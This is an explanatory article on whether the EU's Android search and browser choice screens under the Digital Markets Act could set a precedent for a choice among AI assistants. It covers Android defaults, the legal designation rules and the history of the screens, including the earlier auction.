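# EU choice screens on Android phones as a precedent for choosing among preinstalled AI assistants

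## What decides which AI assistant a new Android phone opens?

A choice screen lists competing services and lets the user choose which one the device will use by default. Since March 2024, EU law has required Google to show two choice screens on new Android phones, one for the search engine and one for the browser. Neither screen covers AI assistants, which use a generative model to answer requests and may act in other apps. Phones now come with these assistants too, such as Google's Gemini, which competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Perplexity.

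Around 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, according to the European Commission's Q&A *Alphabet specification proceedings*. An assistant that those phones open at the press of a button has a large head start. Regulators, rivals and device manufacturers therefore have reason to ask whether the EU's choice screens for search engines and browsers could serve as a precedent for assistants. The answer depends partly on how an assistant gets its place on a phone.

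### Setting up a new Galaxy

When a buyer in the EU unpacks a new Samsung Galaxy, Samsung and its partners have already chosen its default apps. These are a mix of Samsung, Google and Microsoft apps, as the Samsung news site SamMobile complains, and some owners may not realise whose app they are using.

During setup, the buyer then has to choose a search provider and a browser, according to Google's *The choice screens* (2024). The chosen search provider is used in the home screen search box and becomes the default in Chrome, and its app is installed if it is missing. The chosen browser opens links tapped in other apps.

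Android setup presents Google's assistant without offering a choice of others. In *Device Setup*, a guide from the American carrier AT&T, the user reaches a screen headed "Meet Gemini, your personal AI assistant" and taps Continue. The next screen lets the user accept or decline hands-free use with the words "Hey Google". Screens for Samsung's own account and services follow. The European sequence may differ in its details, but Google's account of the two choice screens doesn't mention the assistant. Someone who picks DuckDuckGo for search and Firefox for browsing can still hold down the Side button (Samsung's name for the power button) and get Google's assistant. AT&T's *Google Assistant* describes the Galaxy S25 as working this way out of the box, with Gemini already switched on.

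### Google, Samsung and the company that wants in

Google supplies Android and a suite of apps, and it has set conditions for preinstalling those apps. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined these contracts in 2022. Its *Appendix E Google agreements with device manufacturers and app developers* reports that a manufacturer that wants to preinstall any app from the suite must preinstall all of them, with the Play Store on the default home screen and the rest in a Google folder there. Google licensed its Search app and Chrome separately. As the owner of the operating system, Google also decides which parts of Android an outside app can access.

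As the device manufacturer, Samsung adds its own apps, sets what the buttons do by default and arranges the settings menus. Android Authority reported that Samsung offered Gemini, Perplexity and its own Bixby as assistants on the Galaxy S26, its 2026 flagship. In Samsung's *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026), an executive called the company's AI layer "an orchestrator" that brings the different services together.

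Perplexity doesn't make phones or an operating system, so it needs Google or a manufacturer to include it on new phones. The manufacturer may charge for this.

Control does not follow a simple hierarchy, though. Google makes Android, yet its assistant, Gemini, works less well than Perplexity in one Samsung feature. A test version of Samsung's software from November 2026 lets owners build routines that send a prompt to either assistant. Perplexity answers aloud without a tap. Siddiqui (2026), in *Samsung quietly expands Modes and Routines with AI and 7 presets*, found in testing that Gemini only fills in the prompt and waits for a tap, because Google's app blocks Samsung's request to send it.

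### Four kinds of placement

News reports often say that an assistant is "on" a phone. That can mean four separate things.

Preinstallation puts an app on the phone before sale, which saves the user a download but may do nothing more. Even a close partnership may not guarantee preinstallation. Samsung connected Perplexity to its Notes, Clock, Gallery, Reminder and Calendar apps, yet the first instruction on its help page for the S26 is to download Perplexity and log in (Samsung, 2026).

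A default is the service that responds when the user has not named one. The CMA's *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026), a set of proposals on Google's search services, distinguishes system defaults, which a manufacturer, network operator or browser company sets at the factory, from chosen defaults, which the user picks on a choice screen or in the settings. A phone has separate defaults for the search box, web links and the assistant, so changing the first two does not change the third.

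Android implements that third default as the assistant role. The Android Open Source Project's *Android roles* defines a role as a name within the system that comes with certain permissions and privileges. An app can qualify for the assistant role either by responding to requests for help using information about what the user was doing, such as which app was open, or by running an always-on voice service that recognises speech and holds a spoken session. Android Developers' *RoleManager* explains that many apps may qualify for a role while only some can hold it. For voice assistants the limit is one at a time, according to the Android Open Source Project's *About voice interaction*, though that page deals with Android in cars.

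That limit has had an odd effect on Home Assistant, open-source software for controlling devices such as lights and heating. Its developers wanted users to be able to call it by voice. Nibeaudeau (2026) recounts in *A big win for Android interoperability* that Android would keep the listening service running after a restart only if Home Assistant held the assistant role. A person who wanted to switch off a lamp by voice therefore had to remove Gemini as the phone's assistant.

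An entry point is a button press, gesture or spoken wake word that opens an assistant. The app that holds the assistant role does not necessarily open from every entry point. The Android Open Source Project's *User Interface Compatibility* includes an old rule for Android 8 that tied the designated assist gesture to the assistant the user had selected. On a Galaxy, however, Samsung's *How to use Gemini on your Galaxy phone or tablet* treats the default assistant and the long press of the Side button as separate settings. A long press on the home button or navigation handle opens Circle to Search, a Google feature for looking up whatever is on the screen. The CMA found no way to switch that feature to another search provider.

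Wake words are the hardest to get. Android can listen all day for "Hey Google" because a low-power chip listens first and wakes the main processor only when it detects a likely match. Nibeaudeau writes that Google lets only itself and the phone's manufacturer use that chip. Home Assistant's workaround ran on the main processor, and battery use rose from roughly 1% to 15%. Perplexity answers to its name on the S26 with the screen off, through Samsung's Voice wake-up app, presumably because Samsung has the access that an independent developer lacks.

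A manufacturer can also remove a way of opening an assistant after a phone launches. The S26 launched with the wake phrase "Hey Plex" for Perplexity, but Samsung's first software update removed it, according to Android Central's *Samsung already nuked the only cool thing about the Galaxy S26's AI*. Perplexity stayed on the phone, and owners could still open the app or use the Side button. The wake phrase later returned as "Hey Perplexity".

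Of the four, entry points probably matter most for everyday use. The legal analysis in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) treats the home-button press and the wake word as what actually controls competition, because a rival assistant can go unseen most of the time if Gemini is easier to reach. The Commission took a similar view in July 2026, when it ordered Google to open these entry points to rivals by August 2027 and barred it from making access depend on a default role. Until Google complies, a rival that a user selects for the assistant role will still lack some of the access Gemini had.

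### Why people keep the assistant they are given

Users rarely change defaults. The CMA calls the evidence for this considerable and cites, among other sources, a 2019 meta-analysis of experiments on defaults. But people may also keep a default because they prefer it. In every month since April 2020, a large majority of UK users shown an Android choice screen have picked Google Search. A default's high share therefore does not by itself show how much being the default contributed to it.

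Still, there are good reasons to expect people to keep the default assistant. It already works, so an alternative would have to be enough better to justify the effort of switching. Inattention also plays a part, because a person who has never opened the default-apps menu has not considered whether to use Gemini or Perplexity. SamMobile makes this point about Galaxy phones, where the menu becomes available only after setup and many new owners may not know it exists.

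Switching also takes effort. CMA staff needed six steps to change Chrome's search engine on a Samsung phone. Setting up Perplexity takes more, since Samsung's instructions list six steps to put it behind the Side button and another eight to set up the wake word, including recording the owner's voice. The steps aren't difficult, but an owner may give up at any of them, and someone whose phone already opens Gemini doesn't need to follow them to use it.

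People also read a default as advice, reasoning that if Samsung chose an assistant, it may suit the phone best. Sometimes the advice is explicit. Android's settings page used to list eligible assistants alphabetically. At a manufacturer's request, Google then built an option for manufacturers to place chosen assistants at the top under a heading such as "Optimized for device". Android Authority's *Android may soon recommend you use an 'optimized' voice assistant* (2025) found Samsung already using it: one version of its software labelled Google the "Recommended AI assistant", and the next called it the "AI assistant optimized for Galaxy". Google said the label marks assistants that a manufacturer has verified to work with its own apps. That may well be true and useful to know, but users see the label when they are thinking of switching to another assistant.

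However, people can bypass the default assistant by installing another, such as ChatGPT, and tapping its icon. Using several competing services side by side is called multi-homing, and Samsung says that nearly 8 in 10 users rely on more than two types of AI agent. The figure warrants some caution because it comes from Samsung's internal research and appeared in an announcement promoting a phone with several agents. If it is even roughly right, the default has less effect on which assistants people use at all than on which one gets quick requests made while cooking or driving, when people are unlikely to look for an icon.

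### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's choice screens come from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 regulation that sets duties for the largest digital platforms. It applies to gatekeepers, which the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) describes as companies running large platforms that act as gateways between other companies and their users. The duties cover particular "core platform services", a legal term for services such as operating systems, search engines, browsers and virtual assistants (a category that may or may not include a given AI assistant). They apply to a company once the Commission designates it as a gatekeeper and names the services covered. The Commission designated Google's parent company, Alphabet, on 6 September 2023 for services including Android, Google Search, Chrome, YouTube and Google Play,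 as noted in The Brussels Times' *EU demands deeper Android access for rival AI under tough new rules* (2026). Google has had to comply since 7 March 2024. The DMA duties behind the choice screens fall on Google even when Samsung makes the phone.

### Three senses of "precedent"

Somebody who calls the EU's choice screens a precedent for AI assistants could be making a claim about law, about design or about results.

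The legal claim is that authority to require a choice of assistant already exists. The search and browser screens rest on Article 6(3) of the DMA. Whether that article covers assistants depends on its wording and on which services the Commission has designated. So far, the Commission has acted on assistants under Article 6(7), which deals with interoperability, or giving rivals access to the same phone functions that the platform owner's services use. Its decision of 16 July 2026 opened 11 Android features under Article 6(7) but left manufacturers free to preinstall apps, set defaults during setup and earn money from doing so. Google is challenging the decision in court (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*).

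Other countries can adopt the EU's choice screen design without adopting its law. In Japan, which has its own statute, the Mobile Software Competition Act, Google (2025) announced search and browser choice screens that closely resemble the European ones. The UK may go further. In September 2026 the CMA proposed that Google show a search choice screen at setup or when a user opens Chrome, and repeat the question once a year. AI assistants that meet technical and security criteria could appear on the list. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Faces UK Push To Put AI Assistants on Android* (2026) reports that the CMA expects to decide by the end of the year. Under the CMA's January draft, the screen sets the default search service, so a listed assistant would compete to be the default for search, not to fill the assistant role or open from the Side button.

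The evidence that choice screens work is weak. In a comment to the CMA on its proposals, KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, wrote that there is consensus in the empirical literature that choice screens alone have failed to change market conditions in Europe. It cited an analysis in which the DMA screens lowered the market shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2%. People in those markets had been using Google on their phones for about a decade before they saw a choice screen. Screens may have a larger effect on the choice of assistants, because people's habits are newer, but these results give regulators little reason to assume that the effect would be large.

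## Does EU law already require a choice among AI assistants?

EU law does not require a choice among AI assistants. Article 6(3) of the *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists virtual assistants, along with search engines and browsers, as services for which a gatekeeper may have to show a choice screen. But that duty begins only when the European Commission has designated the gatekeeper's assistant, and it has never designated one.

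Article 6(3) also requires Google to let people remove apps and to make certain defaults easy to change. Both duties follow from Android's designation, so they already apply to assistants, regardless of Gemini's legal status.

### Removing an assistant or changing the default

A gatekeeper must let people "easily un-install any software applications" on its operating system. The only exception is an app that is both "essential for the functioning of the operating system or of the device" and technically impossible for other companies to offer as a standalone product. Gemini would probably not meet the second condition, because OpenAI and Perplexity already offer standalone assistants for the same phones.

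CERRE's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* (2025), a study from a Brussels think tank on regulation, points out that the duty to allow removal of preinstalled apps applies no matter who supplied them, so it should cover Samsung's Bixby on a Galaxy phone. But the duty binds only Google, and Article 6(3) doesn't address a manufacturer that blocks removal in its own software.

CERRE expects more argument over what counts as essential as companies build assistants deeper into operating systems. If Google could show that Gemini had become essential to Android, phone owners would lose the right to remove it. CERRE suspects they would then be less inclined to install a second assistant.

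The duty on defaults covers settings on a gatekeeper's operating system, virtual assistant or browser that "direct or steer end users to products or services provided by the gatekeeper". Android's default assistant setting does this whenever it is set to Gemini. CERRE agrees that the duty applies even if the product users are steered to is not itself designated.

The Commission already applies this rule to AI. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which contains the evidence behind its first review of the DMA, describes talks with gatekeepers about making defaults easy to set. It also reports that Microsoft made the Copilot key on Windows keyboards configurable, so it can open other AI services. The key is a close parallel to the Side button on a Galaxy phone, though Microsoft is a gatekeeper and Samsung is not.

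Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to let users change default settings "easily", but it sets no limit on the number of steps. The European Parliament's resolution *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act*, adopted on 30 April 2026, raises this problem with Windows, where Bing is the default for searches from the taskbar and people have difficulty switching. Article 13(6) helps a little by forbidding gatekeepers to make choices unduly difficult or to offer them in a non-neutral way. A rival could perhaps use it to challenge the settings heading that Google built for "optimized" assistants, but Google would answer that the manufacturer decides which assistant goes under it.

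The duty concerns settings that lead to the gatekeeper's own products, so it doesn't cover a Galaxy button that opens Bixby. Samsung could make that button hard to change without breaching Article 6(3).

Article 6(4) also bars Google from stopping a downloaded app from prompting users to make it the default, and Google must make the change easy for anyone who agrees. ChatGPT can therefore prompt users to make it their default assistant, but only on phones where it is already installed.

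### The prompt at first use

The last sentence of Article 6(3) is the legal basis for the choice screens. When people first use a gatekeeper's search engine, virtual assistant or browser, the gatekeeper must prompt them to choose their default for that service on its operating system "from a list of the main available service providers". This applies only if the gatekeeper's service is "listed in the designation decision". The gatekeeper must also let people choose which search engine its designated browser or virtual assistant uses.

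A phone therefore has to offer a choice of assistants only if the same company is a gatekeeper for both the operating system and an assistant. Search engines on iPhones illustrate the rule. The Commission has designated Apple's iOS and Safari browser but no Apple search engine. As CERRE notes, iPhones show a choice screen for browsers and none for search engines, even though they come with both Safari and a default search engine.

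Android phones show two choice screens because the European Commission has designated Android, Google Search and Chrome. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists 23 designated services from seven companies. None of the services is a virtual assistant, and Samsung is not one of the companies.

### Which products count as virtual assistants?

Article 2(12) defines a virtual assistant as "a software that can process demands, tasks or questions", which may come as speech, writing, images or gestures. In response, the software must either provide "access to other services" or control "connected physical devices".

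Siri and Bixby clearly count as virtual assistants under the DMA, because both take spoken requests, open apps and control household devices. Some respondents to a Commission consultation on the DMA said the Commission should designate the virtual assistants Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant.

Gemini appears to qualify too, because it does what Google Assistant used to do on a Galaxy phone and can act in other apps. The definition concerns what the software does for the user, so it does not matter that a generative model now produces the replies.

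ChatGPT is harder to classify. It processes a request when it drafts a letter, but it doesn't give access to another service, as it clearly does when it books a table. The more it does tasks like booking, the better it fits the definition. CERRE records that OpenAI launched its Operator agent with partners including OpenTable, DoorDash and Uber.

But ChatGPT might also count as a search engine under the DMA, whose definition covers services that let people search "in principle, all websites" and that return results in any format. In 2025, CERRE found arguments both ways but thought it more accurate to say that AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks for the user) rely on search engines than that they are search engines.

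The European Commission has since classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), as announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, date the decision to 31 August and explain that it brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits. They had argued for this classification since 2023, partly because the DSA also defines a search engine by its ability to search, in principle, all websites. The Commission would now find it awkward to deny that ChatGPT's search function is a search engine under the DMA. However, the August decision does not create any DMA duties or require a choice screen.

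Someone could argue that legislators never meant the DMA's category of virtual assistants to cover generative AI, an objection that applies to all the newer products. Virtual assistants weren't in the Commission's original proposal. Legislators added them while the Commission was examining the market for connected household devices, with a focus on voice assistants such as Alexa. CERRE sees traces of this in the DMA's text, including the reference to controlling devices.

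CERRE doesn't find this decisive, because legislators settled the wording in closed negotiations and their reasons are not public. It concludes that current AI assistants fit the definition. That seems right for assistants on phones, since it would be strange if Google could escape a definition that covers Google Assistant by installing a more capable replacement. CERRE is less sure that the definition would cover future software that acts on needs it has inferred, because nobody would have given it a demand, task or question.

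### How the Commission could designate one

Meeting the definition does not make a product subject to the DMA. Under Article 3(2), the law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper for a service if it passes these tests:

- Its EU turnover was €7.5 billion or more in all three of its latest financial years, or its market value averaged €75 billion or more in the latest one, and it offers the service in at least three member states.
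- In the latest financial year, 45 million or more people in the EU used the service each month, and 10,000 or more EU businesses used it over the year.
- The service reached both user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

Once a company passes the thresholds, it has two months to notify the Commission. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it, and the duties apply six months after designation. A company that passes the thresholds can still argue that its service is not an important gateway, as Google did successfully for Gmail.

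By April 2026, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the DMA's thresholds. A lack of ordinary users probably does not fully explain this, since Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function alone at 159.1 million, more than three times the minimum.

The number of business users is a more likely obstacle, because the DMA counts them differently for each type of service. For a search engine, the count includes every business whose website is in the index. For a virtual assistant, it includes only developers who have offered an app for that assistant or a function that makes an existing app accessible through it. This definition suited Alexa, for which outside developers wrote small add-ons called skills. But an assistant that navigates shops' websites by itself may deal with thousands of businesses that aren't counted because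 they have built nothing for it.

CERRE suggests counting any business that an assistant calls on, but admits that this takes "a bit of a leap". The Commission could also rewrite the counting rules through a delegated act, a measure the DMA empowers it to adopt itself. CERRE recommends doing this before designating an AI assistant.

The three-year test also causes delay. Some respondents asked the European Commission to shorten the period because AI services change so quickly, but *DMA Review*, the Commission's questions and answers on the findings, confirms that the criteria will not change.

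#### Designation without the numbers

Article 3(8) allows the Commission to designate a company that misses the thresholds. The Commission must show that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that its service is an important gateway between businesses and users, and that its position is entrenched or soon will be. The factors it can consider include data advantages, ownership of related services, and "behavioural bias" that makes people less likely to switch services or use several at once. The Commission could cite Gemini's place on Android when addressing each of these factors.

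The Commission first carries out a market investigation, which it aims to finish within 12 months. It used this route to designate Apple's iPadOS in April 2024, and in November 2025 it opened two investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. Three member states can jointly ask it to open an investigation. Entrenchment is hard to prove for assistants while people are still trying several of them, and CERRE said in July 2025 that this would be very difficult.

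The Commission can also act before a company is entrenched, if it foresees that the company soon will be. But Article 17(4) limits the duties it can impose on such an "emerging" gatekeeper to a short list, which does not include Article 6(3). The company might have to give rivals access to technical features or let users take their data elsewhere, but it would not have to show a choice screen.

The DMA's timing is unfortunate because it provides for a choice screen only after a company has become hard to dislodge. CERRE expects people to make better use of a choice screen while the market is unsettled and they are less biased towards the familiar.

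### Three cases on a Galaxy

If the Commission designated Gemini as a virtual assistant, Google would be the gatekeeper for both Android and the assistant. A choice screen would then have to appear even on phones Google doesn't make, such as Samsung's Galaxy phones, as it already does for search engines and browsers. The list would presumably include ChatGPT, Perplexity and Bixby, since a service doesn't need to be designated to appear on it.

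The timing of the screen is less certain. Article 6(3) requires it when someone first uses the gatekeeper's service. If Samsung set a phone to open Bixby, the owner might not see the screen until they opened Gemini, unless Google showed it during setup. Google would also have to ask which search engine Gemini should use. CERRE warns that replacing the search index behind an AI agent may be technically difficult, so the choice of search engine could be harder to implement than the choice of assistant.

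If the Commission designated ChatGPT but not Gemini, no choice of assistants would appear on a Galaxy. OpenAI would be a gatekeeper, but it has no phone operating system that steers people to an assistant, and Google, which does, would have no designated assistant. OpenAI would only have to let people choose ChatGPT's default search engine. A Galaxy owner could therefore choose a search engine in ChatGPT and still get Gemini from the Side button.

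If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine instead, even that question would not arise, because Article 6(3) requires no prompt from a company whose only designated service is a search engine. A DMA designation modelled on the August decision under the Digital Services Act would therefore produce no new screen on any phone, so that decision is a poor guide to what would help people choose an assistant.

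As long as Bixby remains undesignated, no one has to show a choice screen if Samsung makes it the default on every Galaxy phone. Designating Bixby alone would change little, because Samsung, like OpenAI, is not a gatekeeper for an operating system. Samsung would have to offer a choice of search engine within Bixby, as OpenAI would within ChatGPT. Users would get a choice of assistants on the phone only if Gemini were designated, and Bixby would then be one of the options.

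By the same reasoning, designating Siri would bring a choice of assistants to iPhones and iPads but not to Samsung Galaxy devices, because Apple is a gatekeeper for the iPhone and iPad operating systems. CERRE points out that Apple might be able to avoid this requirement. Apple already uses OpenAI for some of its AI features. If an outside company supplied the whole assistant, so that it no longer counted as Apple's own, Apple would not have to show a choice screen on either device, however large the assistant became.

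### Enforce, amend or wait

The Commission had to review the DMA by 3 May 2026 and published its report on 28 April. It found the law fit for purpose and proposed no amendments. It promised to "further assess" whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants. The staff document adds that the Commission might investigate whether AI services need their own category. Neither document sets a deadline.

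According to the questions and answers, one reason for the delay is that the Commission has to decide whether an AI service is part of a service it has already designated or a separate one. If Gemini were part of Android or Google Search, many DMA duties would already cover it, but there would be no designated assistant to trigger the prompt. The DMA's annex favours treating it as separate, because companies must treat services as distinct if they belong to different legal categories, even when those services are offered as an integrated whole.

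The Commission had opened a separate consultation on AI in August 2025. Its staff sorted the responses into three schools of thought.

Many respondents wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly. They prioritized opening operating systems to rival AI services and sharing search data. The Commission has largely taken this approach, including in its July 2026 order on Android. These measures can make a rival assistant work better once someone has chosen it, but they don't require users to choose one.

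Many others wanted to amend the law. Some proposed a new category for generative AI, covering models and chatbots, and some proposed extending the definition of a search engine. A new category alone would not give users a choice of assistants. The prompt in Article 6(3) covers search engines, virtual assistants and browsers, so that duty would have to be extended too. Designating Gemini under the existing virtual assistant category would be a simpler way to require a choice.

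A smaller group, including gatekeepers and organisations affiliated with them, urged caution, arguing that competition in AI is strong and that the services are too new to regulate. They have an obvious interest in this answer, but they have a point about competition between chatbots, since people can and do use several. The argument is weaker for phones, because someone who uses ChatGPT at work every day may never have changed what their phone's Side button opens. Competition between chatbots therefore doesn't guarantee competition between assistants on phones.

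CERRE's own proposal falls between the first two camps. Under it, the Commission would designate AI assistants as virtual assistants once they are entrenched, which is quicker than changing the law. Legislators could write a new definition later, when it is clearer how far assistants act on their own. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly power, wants the Commission to designate them immediately.

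In a resolution adopted two days after the Commission's report, Parliament described Gemini, Siri and Microsoft's Copilot as increasingly becoming gateways to information, commerce and digital services. It asked the Commission to examine promptly whether gatekeepers use such tools to weaken competition, including through default settings and pre-selection. Parliament didn't ask for any virtual assistant to be designated, though it did ask the Commission to assess whether cloud computing providers meet the criteria for designation. It also advised against reopening the scope of the DMA without clear justification, which puts it closest to those who want enforcement.

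The Commission may be able to require a choice screen without designating an assistant. Article 12(2)(g) lets it extend a duty that governs the relationship between several of a gatekeeper's designated services to the relationship between a designated service and the gatekeeper's other services. The choice screen duty seems to qualify, since it governs how Android leads people to Google Search and Chrome. The Commission could perhaps extend it to how Android leads people to Gemini, even if Gemini is not designated.

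To update the duties, the Commission would first need a market investigation, with a report due within 18 months, showing that Google's conduct limits competition or is unfair in ways the current duties don't address. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, could then block the update. In its existing report, the Commission leaves this option open by promising to consider whether to update any duties for AI services, but it doesn't mention choice screens in that context.

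As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any virtual assistant under the DMA. It could consider doing so when it reviews each gatekeeper, which it must do at least every three years. The review covers whether the gatekeeper's list of designated services needs to change, and the Commission scheduled Alphabet's review for 2026.

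## How do the EU's choice screens on Android work?

Google shows two choice screens during setup, one for search engines and one for browsers. Most buyers of a Samsung Galaxy probably see only the search engine screen, because Samsung makes its own browser the default. The screens gradually reached this form as the European Commission and Google's rivals found faults in earlier versions. The first version appeared on Windows computers.

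### Microsoft's browser ballot

*Choice Screen Auctions* (Ostrovsky 2020) traces the idea of a choice screen to 1999, when Microsoft proposed offering a choice of browsers during its negotiations with the US Department of Justice, but nothing came of it then. Ten years later, the European Commission objected that Microsoft tied its Internet Explorer browser to Windows, which put it on more than 90% of personal computers regardless of its merits. Microsoft settled the case by agreeing to show Windows users in Europe a list of browsers, and this "browser ballot" ran from 2010 to 2014.

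The ballot displayed five browsers prominently and seven more to anyone who scrolled sideways. The Commission saw this as a compromise between a list people would use and one open to as many browser makers as possible. Google's *EU DMA Compliance Report* (2025) quotes the Commission's reasoning because Google later borrowed the layout.

The ballot also worked only if Microsoft kept showing it. From May 2011 to July 2012, a technical error removed it from one version of Windows, and about 15 million users were not shown it. Microsoft admitted responsibility, and the Commission fined it €561 million.

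### The Google Android case

In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for using its contracts with phone makers and network operators to protect its search engine. For example, phone makers had to preinstall Google Search and Chrome to get the Play Store.

Google appealed to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. In September 2022, that court upheld most of the decision and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, but annulled the part about payments to companies that preinstalled no rival search engine on an agreed range of devices. Google appealed again, and the higher court dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026).

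The judgment supports the reasoning behind choice screens. The Court of Justice accepted the finding that people are biased towards the apps already on their phones. It agreed that Google had not shown that user preferences or the quality of its services alone explained people's behaviour. The Court also held that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without Google's conduct.

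A regulator could apply the same reasoning to a preinstalled AI assistant. But in a competition case it would have to prove that a company had abused a dominant position, which the DMA does not require.

### From extra apps to paid places

Google's first screens after the 2018 decision arrived in 2019 and suggested search apps and browsers that were not already on the phone. Google's *Presenting search app and browser options to Android users in Europe* describes how the Play Store would show these suggestions and let people install as many as they liked. People then got instructions for placing icons and changing defaults, and if they had installed a search app, Chrome asked whether they wanted to switch its search engine. The screens made rival apps easier to find, but Google's own apps stayed where they were unless the user replaced them.

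In March 2020 Google introduced a screen that made people choose a default search engine during setup. Requiring a choice addressed users' inertia, which the earlier version had not done. However, the screen normally listed only three rivals alongside Google, and those rivals had to bid for their places.

Google ran a separate auction in each of 31 European countries. Each search engine bid the amount it would pay each time a user chose it. The three highest bidders appeared on the screen, and whichever one the user chose paid Google the fourth-highest bid. Google called this a "fair and objective method" of filling the places and said the money would help it develop Android.

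Ostrovsky showed that the payment rule favoured search engines that earned a lot from each user over those that many people wanted. In his example, two bidders compete for one place beside Google. The table applies his figures to 1,000 new phones.

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from each user | $10 | $20 |
| Share of people who choose it if they see it | 10% | 1% |
| Users gained from 1,000 phones | 100 | 10 |
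| Total revenue from those users | $1,000 | $200 |
| Highest bid it can afford per user | $10 | $20 |

Engine A would attract ten times as many people as engine B and earn five times as much from the place on the choice screen. But B wins the auction because it can afford to bid $20 per user, while A can afford only $10. B pays A's losing bid of $10 for each of its 10 users, so Google collects $100 and keeps the other 990 people.

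Suppose Google instead charged for each appearance on the screen. A could bid up to $1,000 to appear on those phones, and B only $200. A would win and pay $200, and Google would keep 900 people. By charging per user, Google takes in $100 less from the auction but keeps 90 more people, who are worth far more than $100 if Google earns roughly as much per person as A and B do.

The rule may also affect how search engines treat their users. Ostrovsky assumes that an engine can raise its revenue by becoming less popular, for instance by showing more intrusive advertisements. In his model, each engine divides a fixed total, *t*, between popularity, *q*, and revenue per user, *t* − *q*.

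If the engine pays for each appearance, the place is worth *q*(*t* − *q*) to it, which is highest when *q* = *t*/2, however many others bid. If it expects to pay a price *p* for each user, it earns *q*(*t* − *q* − *p*), which is highest when *q* = (*t* − *p*)/2. More bidders raise the price, which makes popularity less worthwhile. Under the model's assumptions, an engine facing *n* bidders, including itself, settles on *q* = *t*/(*n* + 1). It devotes a third of its total to popularity when there are two bidders and a tenth when there are nine.

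Ostrovsky had no direct evidence that search engines changed their products in this way, but the auction results fit the simpler prediction about who would win. The search engine info.com won a place in all 31 countries in each of the first three rounds, although its app had fewer than 50,000 installs worldwide. DuckDuckGo, whose app had more than 10 million, won a place in every country in the first two rounds. In the third, it won only in Bulgaria, Croatia, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together had about 2% of the 31 countries' population.

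DuckDuckGo said it had to bid less because its commitment to privacy meant it earned less per search. Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees, refused to take part at first and later won only in Slovenia. Some popular engines won, including Microsoft's Bing in many countries, but Ostrovsky found no meaningful correlation between a search engine's popularity or quality and its success. He thought charging for each appearance might be enough to fix the problem.

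### Free places

After more feedback from the Commission, Google dropped the auction, made participation free and lengthened the list, as it announced in *Changes to the Android Choice Screen in Europe*. The new screen went live on 1 September 2021.

Like Microsoft's ballot, the revised screen had a top group of five and a lower group of up to seven. The top group showed the five most popular search engines in each country, in random order. gHacks' *Google ends search provider auctions on Android* names the web analytics service StatCounter as the source of the popularity figures. If more than seven services qualified for the lower group, Google drew seven at random each time the screen appeared, according to 9to5Google. A little-known search engine could therefore get some exposure without outbidding anyone. Qwant (2021), a French search engine, called the change "undeniable progress".

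But the screen offered no choice of browser, and Google did not show it on its own Pixel phones.

### The DMA screens

Google added a browser choice screen and extended the choice to Pixel phones in March 2024, when it had to comply with the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It also planned a search choice screen for Chrome on other systems, including Windows and iPhones.

At first Google kept the five most popular services at the top. An update it sent to manufacturers in June 2024 put all the listed services in random order. The update also added a short description of each service, visible without opening anything, presumably to help people who did not recognise the smaller names.

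At the same time, the search list shrank from 12 places to eight, and Google filled them all by popularity, dropping the random draw that had given obscure search engines a chance. In *Android and Chrome's DMA Search Choice Screen*, a discussion on the forum of the small search engine Mojeek, a contributor complained that Google only lists services that are already popular. A longer list would help less popular services, but people would have to read more unfamiliar names before they could use their phones.

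Phones already in use were harder to reach, because Google doesn't control the updates that other manufacturers send out. After June 2024, Google approved updates for older models only if they included the choice screens. People whose phones received the update got a notification that stayed until they chose.

Users could still ignore the notification, so in November 2024 Google released a stricter version. Anyone who ignores it for a certain period must choose a browser and a search engine before continuing to use Chrome or Google Search. Around the same time, manufacturers told Google that they did not plan to send such updates to their Android 12 phones, and Google started building another way to deliver the screens. By the end of May 2025, Google had shown choice screens on 472 million phones and computers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Alphabet's Second DMA Compliance Workshop*.

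### What the buyer of a new phone sees

The screens appear once, during setup, whether or not the buyer signs in to a Google account. A buyer without an internet connection gets a reminder to finish later. Buyers have to choose again on a new phone, even if they copy data from their old one, and after a factory reset.

An introductory page explains the purpose of the screens and what the choices will do. The browser list comes next, followed by the search list. Google's *Search Choice Screen* and Google's *Browser Choice Screen* set out these rules for the two lists:

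| | Search engines | Browsers |
|---|---|---|
| When the list appears | The phone comes with the Google Search app and has Google's search box on the home screen | Chrome is the default browser |
| Maximum number of services | 8 | 12 |
| Order | Random each time | Random each time |
| How Google selects them | Play Store installs in that country | Play Store installs in that country |
| What the choice sets | The home screen search box and the search engine in Chrome | The browser that opens links from other apps |

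The buyer has to scroll through the whole list before choosing. Google estimates that the vast majority of phones show at least five options before any scrolling. If the chosen app is not on the phone, Android downloads it.

A service has to apply for a place on either list. For both lists, the company must offer a free app in the Play Store with at least 5,000 installs, support English or a local language, and keep up with new versions of Android. Each company can list only one app per country, and no government outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) may control the company. A browser's main purpose must be browsing the web. A search engine must cover the entire internet, work as a default in Chrome and provide its full service inside its own app.

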